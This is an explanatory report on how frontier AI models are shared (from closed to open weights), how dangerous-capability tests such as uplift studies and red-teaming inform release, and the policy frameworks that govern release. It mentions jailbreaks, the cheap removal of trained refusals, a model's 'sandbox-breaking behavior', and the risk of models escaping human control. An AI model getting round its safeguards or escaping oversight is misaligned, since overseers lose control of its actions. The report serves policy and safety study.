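# Norms for sharing frontier AI models and the role of dangerous-capability evaluations

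## Ways of sharing a model and what a dangerous-capability test measures

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model. After training a frontier model, a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google must decide who may use it and in what form. The model is closed if the weights stay on the developer's servers and outsiders can only send it requests, and open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

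Since 2023, developers have increasingly tied decisions about sharing models to dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the attention goes to biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the possibility that a model escapes human control. Most proposed norms for sharing frontier models amount to rules about who should get access given particular test results.

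### The ladder of access

Most ways of sharing a model fall between fully closed and fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from most closed to most open: a fully closed system, which outsiders may not know exists; staged release; hosted access; access for other people's software (an API); downloadable weights; and a fully open system, which includes the training data and code.

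A year earlier, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had explained the reasoning behind the middle levels. A developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of its file. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-3. Approved users sent requests, and OpenAI could watch for spam or other banned uses and cut off offenders. This kind of access needs use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get round the rules. Once users have the file on their own computers, the modification controls are very hard to maintain, and when they fail, the use controls tend to fail too.

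For dangerous capabilities, five rungs matter most.

| Who has access | What they can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Use and alter the model, often with few safeguards | Log all use, restrict it, shelve the model |
| Outside evaluators | Probe the model before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Limit the depth of testing, end access |
| Vetted partners | Use abilities that the public version blocks | Check identity and purpose, monitor, cap use, expel a partner |
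| The public, through a service | Send requests, build products, sometimes train a custom version on the developer's servers | Filter, monitor, ban accounts, patch, withdraw the model |
| Anyone, through open weights | Run, alter, combine and pass on the model in private | Publish a newer version and hope that people adopt it |

Letting only staff use a model exposes it least but still carries risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, points out in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a model may do harm before any outsider has an account if it acts on its own or if a capable thief steals its weights during training.

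Anthropic's November 2026 release shared one underlying model at three levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Three outside evaluators tested it first: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the nonprofit METR, and Frontier Design. The public then got the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which uses programs called classifiers to screen requests. They block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers instead. Organisations that pass a verification programme can use the same model with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2. Some business customers outside the programme can also use Mythos, but only inside a product that scans code for flaws.

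A developer that hosts its model can loosen or tighten the safeguards. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than its predecessor, with safeguards that the company describes as equally robust. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, however. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to detect new attacks. Paying customers could not opt out, although they could with older models.

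Models shared at intermediate levels of access can also leak. Partners can share passwords, and Solaiman considers restricted downloads especially unreliable because the developer cannot see when one researcher passes a file to another. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before its planned release of the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

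Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. A developer that releases open weights can do none of these to downloaded copies. People who download the weights can also remove trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

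A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases open models, so the concern does not come only from closed competitors. Permanence also appeals to users. The UK AI Security Institute lists among the benefits of open weights a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue, and the ability to run the model without sending any data back.

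After a developer publishes a model file, hardware costs still limit who can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, while a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Users can also rent the hardware. Cost therefore slows the spread of the largest models and favours well-funded groups, but it does not give the developer control over access, because the developer cannot raise the price when something goes wrong.

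Staged release means widening access to a model step by step, with a decision at each step. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any size, but it could not have taken back the sizes already released. The host of a closed model, by contrast, can restrict access again after widening it.

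### Kinds of test

A capability test measures the most a model can do for someone who tries hard, rather than what it does for an ordinary customer. A refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because a determined user may find a way around it. Developers therefore often keep a test version that seldom refuses, and testers try to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, added tools and further training, a process called elicitation. Whether the safeguards work is a separate question, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the model alone and the whole system, including its filters.

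Question sets are the cheapest method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models passed the specialists' biology score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% above it. A developer can run a set like this within days. However, it measures knowledge, and a lack of knowledge may not be what stops an attacker.

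A bottleneck test covers only the step of an attack that experts believe defeats most people who attempt it. If they believe that novices fail at the laboratory work, testers might give the model images and notes from a virology experiment that has gone wrong, ask it to identify the fault, and compare its answers with those of specialists. If the model does much worse than the specialists, the result suggests that it wouldn't get a novice past the bottleneck. That conclusion depends on the experts having chosen the right step. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that an attacker might combine two models with complementary strengths to overcome a bottleneck that neither model could overcome alone.

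The equivalent narrow test for cyberattack has the model attack one piece of software. On a benchmark called ExploitBench, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 "capability flags" (markers of progress) in attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, against 5.56 for its older Opus 4.8. A real intrusion has many more stages, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks isolated from real systems. The model might begin with control of one office computer and have to find passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database without human help. The testers record how many of these stages it completes. Unlike single-task tests, this can reveal that a model can do every step but fails to connect them into a complete attack.

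In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They often test a model's safeguards by writing "jailbreaks", requests designed to get past its refusals and filters. The UK AI Security Institute found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months apart from it, but it still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Specialists can also test the upper limit of a model's ability. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on hard scientific tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimates are expert guesses, since nobody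 tested how long the work would take without the model.

In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do at a harmful task or a harmless stand-in. In the Institute's study, people without a science background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible set of instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds compare successes with failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. This is a large effect on writing instructions, but the result does not cover carrying them out in a laboratory.

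The remaining method is to compare the model with one that people already have. This comparison estimates marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical biology know-how while preparing the model in 2025. The model scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

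According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can judge a new model safe by comparing it with an existing one in two ways. Either the new model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or it is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe and will get the same safeguards. The second argument doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

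### From a score to a decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of how such results should govern release. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper argues that test results should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. As a rule of thumb, it proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

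A developer could still release a model after a worrying result. It could limit the number of users, forbid certain applications, remove tools such as web browsing, monitor outputs more closely or offer a smaller model, and could widen access as evidence of safety built up. Nearly all of these measures require the developer to keep control of the model. If it releases the weights openly, its main remaining choice is what to publish, perhaps a smaller model or one with some abilities trained out.

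Developers have since written versions of this link into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. The details differ, but the reasoning has five steps: threat, threshold, test, safeguards, and access level. The following example applies them to an imaginary model, Heron, using invented numbers.

The developer first describes a threat, which must specify both a person and a harm. In this case, someone with basic biology training, working alone, uses Heron to help produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer then sets a threshold, with advice from biosecurity experts and before anyone sees a score. Heron must not raise novices' success rate by more than 5 percentage points on a harmless laboratory task chosen because it requires similar skills. Finally, the developer runs an uplift study with a version of Heron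 that seldom refuses. The success rate is 10% for novices with only the internet and 30% for those with Heron. The uplift is 20 percentage points, four times the limit.

So the developer adds safeguards and tests again, this time with everything switched on. Suppose red-teamers get one harmful request in ten past the filters. As a rough model,

remaining uplift = measured uplift × share of harmful requests that get through

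which gives 20 × 0.1 = 2 points, inside the limit. The multiplication is crude, because one reliable jailbreak could restore most of the 20 points to whoever knew it. On a hosted service, however, the developer has some chance of noticing the jailbreak and can patch it for everybody.

The remaining choice is the access level. Heron can be released as a monitored public service. Known virology laboratories might get it without the filters, subject to checks on who they are and what they are doing. Its weights cannot be released openly, because the filters are not part of the file and the trained refusals are easy to remove, so the share of requests that get through would rise from a tenth to practically all. The remaining uplift would then be 20 points, even though the model and its test score are unchanged.

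A lower score would not settle the matter either. Suppose Heron had raised success by only 4 points. The service could then open without special filters, but that result reflects only the prompts and tools testers had that month. The Frontier Model Forum advises leaving room for better techniques, and perhaps giving results an expiry date. A host can retest next year and add filters if the score has risen. Whoever publishes weights must allow at release for everything others will later do to them, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for concern should be lower for open weights than for closed models. For Heron that might mean 2 points instead of 5, in which case a score of 4 would again permit the service but rule out the download.

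Measured uplift also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Novices using Heron were compared with people using a search engine. If a rival's open-weight model already gave novices 19 points of uplift, Heron's weights would add only one point, and a developer who counts only marginal risk could publish them, making Heron part of the baseline for the next developer's test.

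## The bodies that write release norms and what they have agreed

In the Heron example, the developer alone chose the limit and the baseline. Since 2019, companies, governments and researchers have been trying to write shared rules for developers. They now broadly agree on the steps a developer should take before releasing a frontier model, but they have almost no agreement on which evaluation results should stop a release.

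### Early attempts, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 as an experiment, hoping other developers would do the same, but none had promised to. By 2022, several companies had much stronger language models, and each handled release in its own way. That spring, for instance, Google kept its PaLM model in-house, while Meta gave researchers the weights of its largest OPT model on request.

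That May, Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford University argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that companies should stop making release decisions alone. They proposed a board, which was never set up, to review researchers' requests for access. Researchers would explain what they wanted to study and what access they needed, and norms would develop from the board's decisions in individual cases.

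A few weeks later Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to their language models, jointly published *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models*. It advised providers to evaluate their models, ban harmful uses, and enforce the ban with measures such as filters, rate limits and monitoring. Those measures work only on a hosted model, so the document was of little use to a developer that planned to publish weights.

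The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, took a position on weights. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published in October 2023, gives advice that depends on the model and how it is released. For frontier models, it recommended that developers start with staged release and restricted access, and consider open availability only after they had gained confidence in managing the risks. It also advised developers to test models before release, but did not specify which results should allow or prevent a release.

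The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) appeared the same month, just before the first international AI Safety Summit. It described nine families of practice, which the government said it did not intend to impose. Under the one that mattered most for release, a developer would set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each, and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The thresholds should rest on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. The government admitted that nobody could yet write a set of tests that would reliably catch all the identified risks, so it suggested setting the thresholds cautiously and considering other evidence, such as expert forecasts.

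At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is probably still the clearest statement by a group of rivals that a risk assessment could stop a release. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea, had no way to penalise a company that ignored them.

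Also in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, brought experts with opposing views on open weights to a meeting at Bellagio in Italy. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, is not binding on any company. It treats release as a spectrum of options and records what the participants agreed on and the many questions they could not settle.

### The Frontier Model Forum

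Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its guidance covers how to test a model and how to compare it with one already judged safe. The guidance sets no common score above which members must hold a model back.

The members have made one agreement that bears on release decisions, and it covers sharing information, not models. Under this voluntary arrangement, which the Forum announced in March 2025, firms can tell each other about flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempted break-ins; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, or let a model act on its own. For example, if one member finds in testing that its new model can handle a step in a chemical attack that no earlier model could, it can warn the others,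 and they can test for the same ability before their next release.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared information of all three kinds and that this has helped them improve the safety and security of their models. Outsiders cannot check this because the exchanges are confidential. At the time of the update, the Forum was planning a trial that would include frontier developers who are not members. Until such a developer joins, it learns only what the members choose to publish, even if it is about to release the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability.

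### The Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also publishes open models, released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It proposes risk thresholds that any developer could use, whereas most of the other documents leave each developer to set its own.

Each kind of risk has a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line and monitor it routinely. If the model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Assessors place a model by considering its capabilities together with the setting in which people will use it and who might use it to do harm.

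In a companion technical report the same month, the laboratory's researchers applied the scheme to leading American and Chinese models of the time and found none past a red line. Most of the models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks too. Those models are now well out of date, but the exercise is still interesting because someone other than the developers put several companies' models on a single public scale. The biology result is also interesting because the researchers could not tell which side of their own lines the models were on.

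No law requires anyone to use the framework, or the companion for open-weight models that Concordia AI later wrote with Z.AI.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice carries more weight than any of these because it is tied to a law, the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms specific to the capabilities of such models, but leaves most of the detail to the Code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups.

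*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text with a statement from the nine people, including Zacherl, who led the drafting of its safety chapter. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. The nine worked for nine months through several rounds of drafts and comments, and they mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They wrote the chapter assuming that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold determines which models the rules cover, but not whether a covered model is safe to release. The drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test.

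#### Conditions for release

A provider that signs the safety chapter must go through the following steps before placing a model on the EU market.

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk on that fixed list, it defines tiers of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
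3. It tests the model, with elicitation at least as good as the likely misusers could manage.
4. It compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, which is the distance between the measured capability and the level it considers unacceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, for abilities that the tests missed, and for safeguards that someone gets round.
5. It proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. If not, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the model again.

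The provider then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the provider explains why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions the argument would fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did, and describes the access that outside evaluators had. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. The provider does not have to wait for the Office's permission to release the model. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

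This is much stricter than the Seoul commitments. A company still chooses its own tiers, but it has to justify them and explain its margin to a regulator, so it can no longer just publish a vague threshold.

#### Open-weight models

The AI Act spares many open-source developers some paperwork, but not those whose models carry systemic risk. The drafters did not ban open weights or write a stricter tier for them. But safeguards must withstand attacks such as retraining, given how the provider plans to distribute the model, so a provider that publishes weights has to show that the risk would be acceptable without filters or trained refusals. The safeguards listed in the Code include staged access, which can include withholding the weights at first.

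The Code applies the idea of marginal risk explicitly in one place. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would then gain little by stealing them.

The Code is stricter about release. A provider has lighter duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed the full assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it. A provider therefore can't claim the lighter duties just by showing that its model is no worse than a rival's dangerous one.

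#### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and prove its compliance in some other way. Signatories get a more predictable relationship with the regulator. The European Commission (2025) promised to concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code, but following it is not conclusive proof that they have complied with the Act.

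The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's 2025 timetable gave models already on the market until August 2027.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported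 that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them. The law therefore already reaches companies that never signed the Code. Virkkunen added that a company which considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The potential fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

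If the answers to an information request fall short, the Office can test a model itself, which will take staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people; the Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the Office's safety unit. Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Before August, researchers and campaign groups had written to the Commission urging it to use its new powers. One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

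The main test will come when the AI Office thinks a provider's tiers are too lenient. The Code gives the Office a written justification to challenge, and the Act gives it the means to do so. It is uncertain whether 36 people would confront a large American company over a number that the company chose and can defend at length.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea for the American agreement after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. President Trump signed the agreement on 29 September 2026, along with Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.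 Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that produced the agreement, but neither company signed.

The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
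- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord sets no rules about release. Its signatories did not promise to withhold a model after a bad test result, to test before launch, or to treat open weights differently from a hosted service. The outside auditor examines whether the controls operate as intended, not whether the model is too dangerous to release, so a company could publish the weights of a very capable model with all four layers in order. On this point the Accord is weaker than its predecessor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the voluntary commitments President Biden brokered with similar companies in July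 and September 2023 included internal and external testing before release.

The Accord is new in addressing how companies are organised. A board committee that receives an outside auditor's report cannot as easily claim later that it did not know what the auditor found. The administration's change of position also matters. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Officials had also distrusted many evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

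The document has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It set no penalties and originally no dates, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it established no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies had already done or promised some of what it covers, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the same report, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing, while a colleague, Shri Narayanan, saw an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start, and the signatories say it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. For now, binding duties in the US come mostly from a few states, including California, New York and Illinois.

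Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) reported that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have had a board committee review compliance. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. Outsiders will be able to see by the new year which companies have hired auditors, but they will learn much less from this if the auditors' reports go only to the board. The Accord does not oblige companies to publish those reports.

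### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which does not yet have a text. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek the compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

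Independent checks and disclosure could both affect how developers release models, but Burnham has not proposed a condition for release or a role for particular tests. The compact also would not bind anyone in Britain by itself. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. The G20 is attractive because its members include both the United States and China, but this will also make it hard to agree on detailed thresholds.

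### Who was absent and what they left open

| Agreement | Who has joined | Rule on release | Part played by test results | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined later | None; guidance on testing | Members can warn each other of dangerous capabilities | Voluntary |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework (2025) | The two organisations that wrote it | Routine release, controlled release or suspension | Help to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Voluntary |
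| EU Code of Practice (2025) | 21 companies, and xAI for the safety chapter | Release only if the provider judges the risk acceptable | Show which of the provider's own tiers the model has reached | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act binds non-signatories too |
| White House Accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and the US president | None | Companies monitor capabilities; an auditor checks the controls | No legal force |
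| Manchester Compact (proposed 2026) | Nobody yet | None announced | Independent checks and disclosure of risks, details unknown | Not yet an agreement |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the whole EU Code and the Accord. Meta refused to sign the Code and then drafted the Accord, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the Accord. Meta may well prefer the agreement with no legal force. But the Accord requires little of its signatories, and Microsoft and Amazon still haven't signed it, which shows that signatures are a poor guide to how cautious a company is.

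The more serious gap is in open weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish some of the strongest open-weight models but are party to neither the Code nor the Accord. If the American companies agreed to withhold every model above a certain level, a Chinese developer could publish an equivalent some months later without breaking any promise. Z.AI is a partial exception because it signed in Seoul and helped write an open-weight framework. Many people who depend on open models also had little part in these agreements. They could comment on the EU Code but had no part in negotiating the Accord, and supporters of open weights made their case separately in an open letter in July 2026.

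The signatories in Seoul agreed that a company should set risk thresholds in advance and should not deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below them. The EU's drafters added that the thresholds should be measurable and include a safety margin, and that the AI Office, which has legal powers, should review them. Neither group agreed where the thresholds should lie. Suppose two developers each have a model that, with all safeguards on, raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points. If one has set its limit at 5 points and the other at 15, the first withholds its model and the second releases it, and both have kept the Seoul commitments. In Europe the AI Office could at least dispute the second company's reasons for choosing 15. Under the Accord there is no limit to dispute, and the auditor could truthfully report that every control had worked.

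There are good reasons for not setting a shared numerical limit. The measurements may not be good enough to support one, as the UK government conceded in 2023 and the Shanghai researchers found with biology. A number can also go out of date quickly, which is why the Code's drafters asked for a review about every two years. And a shared limit would be harder to meet for companies that publish weights, because they can't add filters to get under it as companies that host their models can.

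American companies also risk an antitrust case if they agree with competitors not to sell a product. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The firm thinks that even the Accord's promise to meet regularly and establish standards could raise antitrust concerns. Companies avoid much of this risk when a government sets the threshold itself. In June 2026 the US government adopted a threshold for cyber capability without waiting for the industry to agree on one, and classified the details.

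## The case for publishing weights unless added risk is shown

Developers and governments have not agreed how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it. Many supporters of open weights would instead ask how much publishing the weights would add to the risk that people already face. They say the developer should be free to publish unless someone can show that doing so would add much risk.

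This position puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release. Supporters think it belongs there because restrictions have drawbacks too. Without open weights, users have less privacy and depend on models that a provider can withdraw. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that a few companies alone decide what a model should and shouldn't do.

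Supporters also argue that attacks can be stopped at many points besides the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists some of them: social media platforms moderate content, security companies fix software flaws, and sellers of fertiliser and synthetic biology services control the ingredients of weapons. In their view, rules that rely on safeguards in the model itself burden open developers most and leave out defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

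### How to measure added risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for working out the marginal risk of open models. They tried it on several threats, including the automated search for software flaws.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here, hackers working alone, small groups or state-backed attackers use a model to find flaws that they can exploit.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free attack kits such as Metasploit. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them.
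3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough, run the same search tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. A company hosting a closed model could watch for such use, but it would struggle to tell attackers from the many people who look for flaws in order to fix them.
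5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Language models had already extended the reach of one popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

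They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind in early 2024. The same method showed that open models did add risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent, so it doesn't always favour release. Users could train open image models to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop and easily get round any guardrails, and people had already been harmed.

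Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their method and found that six had left steps incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but cannot by itself establish that open models add risk. Such a study also cannot establish that open models add no risk. The method sets out what evidence to collect, and the researchers mainly called for more of it. A presumption that developers may publish in the meantime is a separate judgement about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

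The finding on software flaws is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding such flaws and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute puts the best Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. If defenders get the best tools only a few months before everyone else, the assumptions in the sixth step look much weaker.

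Z.AI has adopted the method in its open-weight framework with Concordia AI, in which Tse and colleagues base the level of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages because it could be misused. It first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered the model more widely through a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

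However, using closed frontier models as the baseline favors release. An open model that matches a closed one can still add risk, because it lacks the closed model's filters and monitoring. How much it adds depends on how well those safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues insist that nobody should assume they work well.

### From the 2024 NTIA report to the 2026 exemption

In 2024, the US government used marginal risk to decide whether to restrict open weights. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote a report on the subject under an order from President Biden. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended no restrictions for the time being. The agency thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

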